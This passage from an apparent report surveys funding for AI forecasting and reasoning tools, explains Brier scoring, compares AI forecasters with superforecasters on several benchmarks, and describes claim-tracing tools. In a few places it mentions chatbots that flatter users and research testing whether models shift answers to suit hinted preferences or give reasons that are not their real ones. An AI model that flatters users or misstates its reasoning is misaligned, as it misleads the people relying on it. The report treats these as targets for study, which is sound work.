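According to a reply to readers of Forethought's newsletter, several projects from the 2025 group were continuing after the summer, in several cases with the foundation's support. The organisers were considering more fellowships but hadn't decided. One of the continuing projects is Deep Future, a scenario-planning tool by Gordon Brander. It asks users about a situation they want to explore, then analyses the forces at work and how they connect. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, Nuño Sempere (2026) recalled meeting Brander at the fellowship and being astonished by the first version, which Brander had written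 with AI coding assistants.

It's encouraging that projects continue, but this is weak evidence that they are useful when the foundation that chose them also pays for them. It would be stronger evidence if a planning department with no ties to the foundation kept using Deep Future for its own decisions.

Some work is also too large for a fellowship. One reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that half the public would think these tools leaned left and the other half right, however fair they were, and proposed training a separate language model for all the projects and publishing all of its training data. A few people on a 12-week stipend couldn't do that, so they have to build on other people's models and hope that users accept them.

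### Fast grants for truth-seeking

The Cosmos Institute gives smaller sums to more people. It runs the AI x Truth-Seeking grants with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech organisation, and the two announced $1 million in cash and computing power. Prime Intellect, a computing provider, is a partner. According to the institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*, each winner in the second group received $1,000 to $10,000 and had 90 days to build a prototype.

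That group came from hundreds of applications. The list of winners has 24 people and 20 projects, including some from Cosmos's general grants, which cover related topics such as human autonomy. Hydrangea labels social media posts whose claims differ from the sources they cite. Bridge is a search engine for evidence and counter-claims. Steve Rathje, a psychologist about to join Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a chatbot that users still enjoy even though it doesn't flatter them. If it works, companies will have less commercial reason to build chatbots that flatter their users.

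A few winners are working on tests instead of products. DeliberationBench, for example, compares how an AI system changes people's opinions with how a discussion among varied people changes them. If the system moves people in a direction that no human discussion does, it may be persuading them without informing them. A good benchmark of this kind could be more useful than another tool, because every developer could use it.

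With grants this small, Cosmos can afford many failures. If each of the 20 projects received one grant, the group cost between $20,000 and $200,000 in cash. But $10,000 doesn't pay anyone's salary for long, and many of the winners are academics or students who already have a salary or don't yet need one. Cosmos Institute reported that the first group had shared early prototypes, including writing tools that keep a writer's own voice. It had scheduled fuller demonstrations for January.

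### Coefficient Giving's call

In its newsletter of 19 December 2025, Coefficient Giving announced a call for projects lasting six months to two years. It planned to give about $8–10 million in total, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million, and its own Forecasting team would choose the projects. At an average of $500,000 each, the money would have paid for 16 to 20 projects.

The first of the call's two tracks was AI for forecasting. Coefficient Giving wanted forecasts that were more accurate and more relevant to decisions. For example, a forecast of emissions with and without a carbon tax is useful to someone who has to vote on one. A rise in a candidate's chances from 45% to 60% may be important news, but it is less useful because most people wouldn't do anything differently in response.

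So the funder was interested in more than programs that produce probabilities:

- **Model builders** would turn a forecaster's reasoning into an explicit calculation, so that other people could change an assumption and see what happens.
- **Question decomposition** would take something vague, such as the overall effect of a policy, and break it into quantities that someone can later measure.
- **Written rationales** would explain a forecast to the person who has to act on it, since a good record alone often fails to convince officials.
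- **Question generators** would supply many new questions with answers due soon, for training and testing AI forecasters.

Anyone who proposed another benchmark for accuracy had to argue that it would improve on the ones that already existed.

The second track, AI for sound reasoning, was open to research as well as tools. Researchers could study whether people are better informed after talking to a model, or whether a model changes its answer when someone rewords the question to hint at a preferred answer. They could also test a model's explanations. For example, if a model recommends rejecting a loan and gives the applicant's short employment history as the reason, a researcher can lengthen the history and ask again. If the recommendation stays the same, the short history probably wasn't the real reason. Coefficient Giving preferred projects that would publish such results on a public website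 and keep adding new models.

This track included tools that trace a common belief back to its first appearance, and others that read a debate and suggest bets the two sides could make. Coefficient Giving was less sure about this track than about forecasting and expected to fund fewer projects in it, though it thought that might change.

It judged proposals on how likely they were to succeed and how much they could improve high-stakes decisions. A realistic budget, relevant experience, or success with a similar method elsewhere could serve as evidence that a proposal would succeed. Relevant experience could mean a background in machine learning, but also having built a popular app or having a good forecasting record. To show how much they could improve decisions, applicants had to explain how their approach differed from current practice and why it would do better. For-profit companies and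 individuals could apply but had to meet a higher standard than nonprofits.

Two other things counted in an applicant's favour but were not required: a connection to global catastrophic risks, and either experience with high-stakes decision-makers or evidence that they wanted the product. Making the second optional helped newcomers, since a good engineer may not know any decision-makers. It was also risky, because forecasters had already spent a decade producing forecasts that few decision-makers used. A team could have won a large grant and built exactly what it promised before looking for anyone to use it.

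The call also shows how small this field is. Benjamin Tereick and Javier Prieto wrote most of it, with substantial help from Finnveden, whose project list had described several of the same ideas two years earlier. They also thanked Cotton-Barratt for discussions and suggestions. This overlap helped turn the ideas into a budget quickly, but it meant many of the people best placed to criticise the plan had helped shape it.

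### The fund closes

Applications closed on 6 February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but it expected to support fewer projects than it had announced. The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving continues to make what it calls "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

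Coefficient Giving did not give a reason in either notice. A general shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than ever before and over 50% more than the previous year. The call's full $10 million would have been less than 1% of that. But the Forecasting Fund granted only about $15.9 million in 2025, so the call would have used between half and two-thirds of a similar annual budget.

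The notices fit two explanations. Coefficient Giving may have decided that forecasting about AI belonged with its other AI work, which would explain why it moved grants to an AI fund. It may also have lost some confidence in forecasting as a cause. Others had stronger doubts, including Marcus Abramovitch in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. Reorganisation alone wouldn't have required cutting the number of new projects, so it seems likely that forecasting also lost some priority.

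The move probably changes which projects can get funded. Anyone who wants to build a forecasting tool must now persuade people whose main concern is the arrival of transformative AI, and may be competing with technical safety research for the same money. That could improve quality, but it's bad for general-purpose tools, and Coefficient Giving had expected most of the call's grants to go to projects with no direct focus on catastrophic risks. The reasoning track may have lost more than the forecasting track, since the closure notice contains a promise of future grants only for forecasting.

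Some existing grantees lost support too. Sempere wrote in April that a grant related to his forecasting newsletter would not be renewed. He asked readers to consider paying for subscriptions so that he could decide whether to continue.

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that Coefficient Giving had also funded, stopped developing new software in 2026. QURI created Squiggle and maintained Guesstimate, both programs for calculating with uncertain quantities, and built RoastMyPost, which uses AI to review writing. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, QURI's founder, Ozzie Gooen, cited a perceived lack of computing power, worry that little time remained before very powerful AI, and an offer to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. QURI has enough money to keep its main programs running for at least four years, but Gooen described fundraising as hard,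 even though QURI usually asked for much less than $1 million a year. Two large funders interested in this kind of work, the FTX Future Fund and Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, both closed fairly quickly, the first when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in 2022.

A project that needs five years of steady work is a poor match for funders who change direction after two. Talented people notice this too, and another year of fundraising isn't very attractive to someone who can get a job at an AI company.

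### Who still pays

Most of the remaining money comes from programmes with a wider purpose. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit in San Francisco that supports ambitious technology, took applications until 31 October 2026 for its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*. One of the call's three parts covers coordination and accountability, including ways for people and AI systems to work together and independent institutions that assess AI risk. Grants typically range from $30,000 to $100,000. According to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants, the programme's total is about $3 million a year, but that also covers subjects as distant as nanotechnology and longevity.

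Foresight Institute staff read the applications first and send the strong ones to technical advisers. The institute favours teams that spend money on computing power instead of a large staff, can reach concrete milestones within one to three years, and want to work in person at the San Francisco or Berlin office. Grantees must publish their code and data. These terms suit two programmers with a good idea for a negotiation tool much better than an organisation that wants to spend three years helping a health ministry use one. Review takes about three months, so applicants from the October round should hear around the end of January 2027.

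The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has also supported QURI, has much more to give. Granted AI, another grant directory, lists a total of $20–40 million for the fund's 2026 round. This includes $14–28 million for a main round that covers AI safety, freedom and fairness, and the rest is for climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. A reasoning tool could fit under several of these headings, but the fund doesn't reserve money for one under any of them. Several recommenders each estimate how much good every applicant would do with successive amounts of money, and software combines their estimates.

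A newer option is the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched in 2026 as it closed its Long-Term Future Fund. The older fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each on average. The new fund starts with about $1 million and is trying to raise more. It will mostly make early-stage grants of less than $150,000 for technical AI safety and AI governance, with forecasting as one of the supporting areas. Full-time staff make the decisions, and applications are always open.

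EA Funds believes good organisations, rather than money, will soon be in short supply. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that people who became rich from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to philanthropy. If so, first grants of $25,000 are valuable now because they create organisations that can use much more money later. Gooen thought donors from Anthropic and similar companies might change the situation, but had not seen this happen when QURI wound down. Both accounts can be true, since new donors may arrive and still prefer technical safety.

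Manifund, which co-hosted the hackathon, has turned towards business. It and Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, set up Surplus, a 12-week incubator for about ten founders that was due to start in late July 2026. AI for epistemics and coordination was the first of its three suggested themes. An early version of the Surplus website offered $100,000 through a SAFE, a contract that gives an investor the right to shares later.

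The organisers encourage founders to form companies because paying customers show quickly whether a product is useful, and because charities can buy from companies and invest in them. Quick feedback is an advantage in a field where results are hard to measure. But policymakers spend little on technology, and a company under pressure to grow may leave them for customers with bigger budgets. Gooen had considered turning QURI's software into a business but concluded that the market was small and that pursuing it would have meant doing less for the researchers the tools were meant to help.

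### Announced and paid

Announcements are a poor guide to how much money people received, so the table separates money announced from money received. It also separates programmes devoted to these tools from wider ones that may or may not support them.

| Programme | Announced | Paid or awarded | Devoted to these tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts essay contest, 2024 | $25,000 | $25,000 to 14 winners | Yes |
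| Manifund and Elicit hackathon, 2025 | $10,000 | $10,000 to 3 winners | Yes |
| Future of Life Foundation fellowship, 2025 | $25,000–$50,000 per fellow | — | Yes |
| Cosmos Institute and FIRE grants | $1 million in cash and compute | $20,000–$200,000 in cash for the second group, judging by the size of the grants | Mostly |
| Coefficient Giving call, 2025–26 | $8–10 million | —, but for fewer projects than planned | Yes |
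| Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, 2025 | — | About $15.9 million | No, also human forecasting |
| Foresight Institute programme, 2026 | About $3 million a year | — | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 | $20–40 million | — | No |
| EA Funds Transformative AI Fund, 2026 | About $1 million to start | — | No |

A dash marks a programme whose announcements give no total for that column. Excluding the fellowship, Coefficient Giving's call accounts for about nine-tenths of the announced money devoted to these tools. If Coefficient Giving changed its mind, the loss could therefore offset most of what the other funders had added.

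### What each kind of funding selects for

An essay contest rewards ideas that a few judges find original and well argued, whether or not anyone can build them. A hackathon favours projects that look good within a few minutes. Cosmos's fast grants favour people who can make a prototype in 90 days and don't need the grant to live on. The fellowship could accept people without a finished idea, provided they could spend a summer in California. Coefficient Giving wanted a detailed plan from a team that had done something similar before, and Surplus wants founders who can find customers.

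These differences matter because some of the most useful work needs time and independence. An independent test of whether popular models flatter their users has to include each new model as it comes out. Helping a public institution adopt a tool can take more than a year, since officials need to approve the purchase, protect confidential data and learn when to ignore the advice. A prize or a 90-day grant can pay for the first version of a test, but $10,000 isn't enough to keep it up to date for two years. Of all these programmes, the call's reasoning track was the best suited to funding independent tests, and its longer grants could have helped institutions adopt tools. Shrinking the track therefore did the most harm to work for which charitable money was hardest to replace.

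More small grants wouldn't fill that gap, and prototypes are now so cheap that their builders may not need much money. A donor with $1 million might do better to give three good evaluation teams two years of funding than to pay for 100 more demonstrations. The argument for small grants is that nobody can reliably pick those three teams in advance. Both kinds of funding are useful if someone is ready to fund the best prototypes with a larger second grant. That was easier to count on while Coefficient Giving had a fund for it.

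Nobody can yet say which approach works best, because the published results are mostly counts of entries, winners and projects still running. The most useful thing to find out is whether anyone outside the field relies on these tools a year later, when the grant has run out. The next most useful is whether people who used a tool made better predictions or ended up better informed than similar people who didn't. Coefficient Giving had listed experiments to test this among the research it wanted to fund.

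Funders also need to know what would have happened without their money. Cosmos turned down most of its hundreds of applicants, so it could get a rough answer fairly cheaply. It could check after a year how many of those who narrowly missed a grant had built their tool anyway. If most of them had, the grants mainly rewarded people who would have gone ahead regardless. With only 20 winners in a group, one exceptionally successful project would distort the comparison, so Cosmos would need to pool several rounds.

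EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on the Transformative AI Fund that break down its grants by size and subject and assess their impact. The first is due before the end of 2026. Forecasting will be only a small part of that fund, but if a funder of reasoning tools published similar reports, donors could compare a $5,000 grant with a $500,000 one.

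## Forecasting by AI: how it works and how accurate it is

Donors have little evidence about most of these tools, but they have more about forecasting because forecasts can be checked against what happens. On questions that are resolved within a few months, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters, which was not true in 2025. Nobody has shown that AI systems match them on questions about the next ten years, which matter more to longtermists.

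### One question, five attempts

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model with scaffolding that takes it through a long research process. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) gives a step-by-step record of one forecasting whether the reference website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025. Donald Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico that January. The forecaster only had to predict whether this one website would show the new name in time, not whether the name would catch on.

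The program started at a probability of 50% and gave the model ten steps. After each step, the model wrote down a new probability, the evidence on both sides and what it still needed to find out. In one attempt, its first search led it to a base rate, meaning how often similar things happen. Attempts to rename places usually fail, so it lowered its forecast to 5%. It then learned that Google Maps had already changed its label, and raised the forecast to 65%. The next six steps settled nothing. In the ninth, it found that WorldAtlas used fixed map images, which someone would have to edit by hand. At the last step, the model reasoned that such sites take one to three years to update, and submitted 28%. The name did not appear in time.

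Murphy's program made five separate attempts and averaged them. The other four missed the point about the images and averaged about 64%, so the final forecast was 57%. This was worse than the best attempt, but nobody could have picked that attempt in advance. The final forecast had a squared error of 0.32, while the five attempts had an average squared error of about 0.36. The average squared error of several forecasts equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance, so the mean's squared error can't be higher than that average.

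Some programs then adjust the pooled probability, for example by moving it away from the extremes if past forecasts were overconfident. Murphy found no clear overall gain from this with the main model. Murphy also had a model rate how typical each piece of evidence would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, then combined the ratings with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. On 80 questions, this was less accurate than letting the model read the evidence and choose a probability.

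A much simpler program can do fairly well. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs bots that give a model a summary of the news and one set of instructions. The model must state how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way the answer could be yes and one way it could be no. It must also give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. These bots regularly reached the top ten in Metaculus tournaments until 2026, when none did. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several search and news services in parallel and pooled the results of multiple runs. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* had already concluded that scaffolding matters much more once everyone uses a leading model.

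### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given for question i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose that Ruth and Omar forecast whether each of ten bills will become law, and five of them pass. Ruth gives every bill a 50% chance, while Omar gives five bills a 90% chance and the other five a 10% chance.

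| Forecaster | Forecast | Bills | Became law | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 50% | 10 | 5 | 10 × 0.5² = 2.50 |
| Omar | 90% | 5 | 4 | 4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² = 0.85 |
| Omar | 10% | 5 | 1 | 4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² = 0.85 |

Ruth scores 2.50/10 = 0.25 and Omar scores 1.70/10 = 0.17. Ruth is perfectly calibrated, since half of the bills she gave a 50% chance became law, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which bills are more likely to pass. Omar is overconfident, since only 80% of the bills he gave a 90% chance became law, but he still gets the better (lower) score because his forecasts help separate the likely bills from the unlikely ones.

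The score can be split to show this:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty is how unpredictable the set of questions is before anyone studies them, in this case 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often events given that forecast happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between that frequency and the overall frequency, so it measures how informative the forecasts are. Ruth's score is 0.25 + 0 − 0 = 0.25, and Omar's is 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.09 = 0.17. If Omar said 80% and 20% instead, his calibration error would be zero and his score would be 0.16.

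Forecasters also get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If they believe an event has probability q but report p, their expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when p equals q, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse.

Some tests convert the result to a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50. Ruth's index is 50 and Omar's is about 59.

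When forecasters are compared on only a few questions, the difference between their scores can depend heavily on a single question. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, compared its forecasts for 16 US Senate races with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket (lower is better), assuming that the Democrat won in Alaska. About two-fifths of that gap comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the eventual winner a 52% chance and the market price implied 43%, both close to a coin flip.

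### Practice questions without human authors

Forecasters need practice to become good, but an AI could attempt thousands of questions a day, more than people can write. Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought therefore recommended using AI to write the questions and record the answers. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) built such a system, FABench, and describe it in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*.

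The system starts from a date in the recent past, such as 1 July 2026. An AI agent reads calendars and news from before that date to find events that were still undecided. It uses a template to turn a scheduled announcement into a question, for example whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. A fixed rule sets the threshold, so nobody can choose it with the result in mind. For one-off events such as elections, an agent writes the question and a second agent rejects it if it is ambiguous or was already settled. The system then looks up the answer in a source named in the question. The first set of 287 questions needed some manual work, and some of the questions came from a process that had access to the outcomes.

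FABench is a test, but developers can also train models on similar material. In reinforcement learning, the model researches a question and gives a probability, and it receives a larger reward for a smaller squared error. This makes the reasoning that led to good forecasts more likely. A single reward depends mostly on luck, since a sensible 70% forecast looks bad three times in ten, so the method needs many questions to distinguish skill from luck.

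A model can also learn the wrong thing if the questions it trains on reveal their answers. An easy way to write training questions is to start from a news article that reports what happened, but the article's wording may end up in the question. Wang and colleagues cite one training set, OpenForesight, in which over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer until its makers edited them.

### Has AI caught up?

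In 2024, two papers suggested that language models were approaching human crowds at forecasting. According to *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), Halawi and colleagues trained a system that looked up news and was nearly as well calibrated as the crowds on five forecasting platforms, while Schoenegger and colleagues pooled forecasts from twelve models and rivalled a crowd on 31 questions. Superforecasters, who are much better than an ordinary crowd, were still clearly ahead.

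The Forecasting Research Institute tracks that gap with ForecastBench, which uses only questions about events that haven't happened yet. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The other half are based on data series, and ask, for example, whether a share price will be higher in a month. The institute adjusts scores for difficulty to compare forecasters who answered different questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the best model in October 2025 scored 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute later extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026.

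AI systems appear to have matched superforecasters a few months earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, has several models make forecasts, and gives their reasoning to another model that decides on the final number.

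The results differ by type of question. On data questions, AI matched superforecasters in May, and 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard by July. Models have an advantage here because they can quickly look up long data series and calculate base rates. Some early leads don't last, though. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March, but only one of them still did in April.

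On market questions, which more often need judgement about one-off events, Cassi was the only named system to rank above the superforecasters. By August its Brier Index was 76.6 and theirs was 75.6, a lead too small to show that Cassi is better.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in July 2024, from 39 people. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that AI was being compared with two-year-old forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound, and the institute itself warned that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

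The Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem because people and bots forecast the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, analysed the spring tournament, which 173 bots entered. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the 297 questions, and the bots couldn't see their answers. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, then compared the two teams' pooled forecasts. The comparison gives a score, where zero means the teams did equally well and a negative number means the professionals won.

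| Tournament | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a near tie between professional forecasters and bots. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Pooling the bots' forecasts helps only if the pool excludes weak bots, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

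In spring, the bots did slightly worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02), but better on numeric questions (+3.47). There were only 21 ordinary numeric questions and nine multiple-choice ones, so this pattern may not hold with more questions.

AI has also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest in which people and bots compete individually. On 20 August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he no longer holds his view from a year earlier that language models can't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now works with Preseen, which sells AI forecasts.

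AI has caught up with superforecasters on ordinary short-term questions. It has probably passed them on questions that mostly require looking up data, but no test clearly shows an advantage on one-off events. AI is also much cheaper. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and thinks general chatbots are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

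### Questions that are still hard

Forecasters can be equally accurate on average and still have large weaknesses. In FABench, the best system used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and scored 58.4 on the Brier Index, meaning its squared error was about 31% lower than that of a constant 50% forecast. Average scores across eight models ranged from 63.2 on health to below 50 on culture and weather. On 76 of the 287 questions, the models did worse on average than a constant 50% forecast, both with and without search.

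Wang and colleagues read the research records to find out why. Some models used a launch date from social media instead of a newer official statement. When every published forecast overestimated a film's opening weekend, the models followed the consensus and treated the few dissenters as unlikely extremes. Models also used true facts about the wrong case, such as the production schedule of a different coin. Better search helps but can't fix all of these mistakes. The models that read the most pages gained the most from search, while Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate model without search, read less than one page per question and gained little.

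Policymakers often need conditional forecasts, such as how crime will change if a city cuts its police budget. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts told him in November 2026 that AI had probably improved but was still behind superforecasters.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not answer the policymaker's question. For example, the economy may do badly in the year after the opposition wins an election, but perhaps only because a recession was already under way and helped the opposition win. An AI forecaster could hold many such factors constant and vary only the election result, but nobody can rerun the election to check its forecasts. The institute is therefore trying the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can load a saved game,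 change one thing, play on many times and compare the results with the AI's forecasts.

AI progress is another weak spot, which is a problem for anyone who wants these tools to help with the arrival of powerful AI. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its speed every year. He cites a forecast from the summer of 2026, when they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, that year. Some experts doubt that forecasters are unusually bad at this subject.

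### How a test can flatter a forecaster

Testing on past events is fast because the answers already exist, but a model may have read about the outcomes in training. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* describes research in which telling a model to forget what it knew didn't work. The only safe method is to choose events later than the model's training text. FABench also had every model answer without search, and the best scored 55.0, too low for a model that had already seen the answers.

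Leaks through a search engine are harder to control. An old web address may now carry updated text, and a page can rank highly because of events after the forecast date. FABench uses a news archive from before that date, plus live pages screened by another model. The screening model isn't given the question or the answer, and in tests that used only live pages, it withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. About four-fifths of the improvement from search came from the archive, which can't contain later news. This suggests that leaks explain little of the result.

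A screening model with access to the answer can distort the test in the other direction. Wang and colleagues describe a rival system, Agentic Time Machine, that hid a legitimate prediction about an award because the prediction had turned out to be right.

When forecasters' scores are close, even a small leak of later information can change which one ranks higher. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review, discusses AIA Forecaster, a system that scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters (lower is better). Its developers found that 1.65% of search results leaked later information. Knowing the answers to 3% of the questions would improve a score of 0.11 by about 0.003, the entire lead. The developers also tested the system on 64 live markets, but said this was too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

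Forecasters can get good Brier scores on easy questions without any insight. If events of a certain kind happen 3% of the time, a forecaster who always says 3% will score about 0.03. Murphy found that differences in difficulty explained 62% of the variation in scores. A score therefore means little without an adjustment for difficulty or other forecasters' scores on the same questions.

ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question. Many of these questions are easy, since about half of the prices were within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, meaning that traders were already nearly certain of the outcome. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that a forecaster who simply copied the price would score a Brier Index of 70.9, and that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse. Only Cassi and the superforecasters looked better than the price, and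 even their leads could be luck once Dominus allowed for the number of entries.

The institute runs its own basic models with and without the market price. They scored about 68 with it and 51.5 without it, so most of their apparent skill came from other people's bets. A tool that repeats market prices is no use when there is no market, and a government choosing between two policies usually doesn't have one.

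FABench's results are more favourable to recent agents. With known prediction-market sites blocked, the agents still did about as well as Polymarket on the 54 questions that had a matching market. Six of the eight models scored between 1.8 points below and 2.7 points above Polymarket on the Brier Index. This suggests that good agents can find much of what traders know, though 54 questions are too few to show that any model beats the market. Alexander's earlier essay, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), repeats a company founder's story of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes the story, but people whose bots lost money have less reason to share their results.

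### Tests that don't need an outcome

Probabilities must follow certain rules, so researchers can catch some forecasting mistakes before the outcome is known. A war can't be more likely to start by June than by December of the same year. If a treaty has a 40% chance of being signed and a 50% chance of being ratified once signed, the chance of both must be 20%. Researchers can ask a model related questions like these in separate conversations and check whether its answers are consistent.

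Suppose a model gives a bill a 60% chance of becoming law and, when asked the reverse question, a 55% chance of failing. The two should add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong. Subtracting 7.5 points from each gives 52.5% and 47.5%. If the bill becomes law, the sum of the two squared errors falls from 0.4625 to 0.4513. If it fails, the sum falls from 0.5625 to 0.5513. The corrected pair scores better either way, so the error in the original forecasts can be detected before the outcome is known.

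Consistency checks are attractive for distant or conditional questions, where waiting for the outcome is slow or impossible, and they are easy to repeat whenever a new model comes out. They can rule out some bad forecasters but can't identify good ones, because a bad forecaster can also pass. Ruth would pass the test for opposites by saying 50% to everything, and a person with a detailed but false theory of history can be perfectly consistent. Developers could also correct the answers automatically so that they add up, without improving the model's knowledge of the subject.

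### Beyond a year

Nearly all of these results are for short-term forecasts. The spring Metaculus questions were about events between January and May, and the FABench questions resolved within a few months of the forecast. Someone deciding how to regulate AI or prepare for a pandemic may need to look five or ten years ahead.

Finnveden's plan to learn from questions with known answers works best for forecasts a few days ahead, less well up to a year ahead, and hardly at all beyond that, because longer forecasts have fewer separate periods to learn from. The years 2021 to 2025 contain about 260 weeks and 60 months, but only one five-year period. Developers could write thousands of five-year questions about that period, but the same pandemic, wars and AI boom would affect the answers. A model that happened to predict the boom would get many of them right, and it would be hard to know whether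 it had reasoned well.

Testing on older periods requires a model that wasn't trained on text about them. A five-year forecast made as if from the start of 2021 needs a model whose training text stops there, and the models that existed then were far weaker than today's. Developers could train a powerful new model on old text only, as Finnveden has suggested, which would allow much longer tests. But they would know how the period turned out, and might favour methods that happened to suit it. They could instead test forecasts of the future, but one made today for the end of 2031 will be scored long after the model that made it is obsolete.

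The remaining option is to train models on human judgement. Finnveden proposed using feedback from superforecasters, policy analysts and researchers who study AI strategy. Their experience is valuable, but some of them have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and a model trained to satisfy them could learn to make the same mistake.

Researchers can partly check whether short-term accuracy predicts long-term accuracy by comparing how methods rank on forecasts one month and twelve months ahead. If the same methods do best on both, there is some reason to use them for longer forecasts, but if the rankings differ a lot, accuracy one month ahead is a poor reason to trust a forecast for 2040.

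## Tools that check claims and trace evidence

Unlike forecasts, many of the claims people argue about concern past events, for which evidence often exists. But it is hard to find that evidence, trace it to whoever first observed something and work out how much it proves. Much of this is patient clerical work, which language models do cheaply. The best-studied tool of this kind is Community Notes, which puts short corrections under misleading posts on the social network X. By June 2026, AI was writing more than half of the notes the public saw.

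### From a claim to its source

Suppose a newspaper reports that speed cameras have cut a town's road accidents by 40%. A claim checker would go through roughly five steps:

1. Extract the claim and make it precise enough to check, by settling which roads and years it covers and whether "accidents" includes minor ones.
2. Search for sources, including any that contradict it.
3. Follow each source to its origin. The newspaper relied on a press release, which relied on a council report, which used police records from twelve roads.
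4. Weigh the evidence. The council had put its cameras where accidents were unusually common the year before, so the number would probably have fallen anyway. Three other newspapers also reported the 40%, but they used the same press release and add nothing.
5. Report what the conclusion depends on, in this case a missing comparison with similar roads that have no cameras.

A mistake at any step can spoil the result. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all five right only 77% of the time. This makes the final report especially valuable, because a reader who can see every step can look for the faulty one instead of just accepting or rejecting the verdict.

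Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes several tools that would use these steps. With provenance tracing, a reader could tap any claim and see the citations behind it, with a reliability score for each link and a warning where sources cite each other in a circle. Reliability tracking would apply a similar method to people. For a politician, it would collect past statements, sort a sample into factual claims, predictions and promises, and score each group separately. A minister might score well on budget figures but poorly on completion dates.

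Public figures would try to game such a score by deleting old mistakes or never saying anything definite. Forethought suggests also tracking who deletes statements and who makes interesting claims. It would score a vague statement by averaging over its plausible meanings, and on controversial subjects it might let users choose which sources to trust. People with bad scores may sue, which is one reason to publish the method in full.

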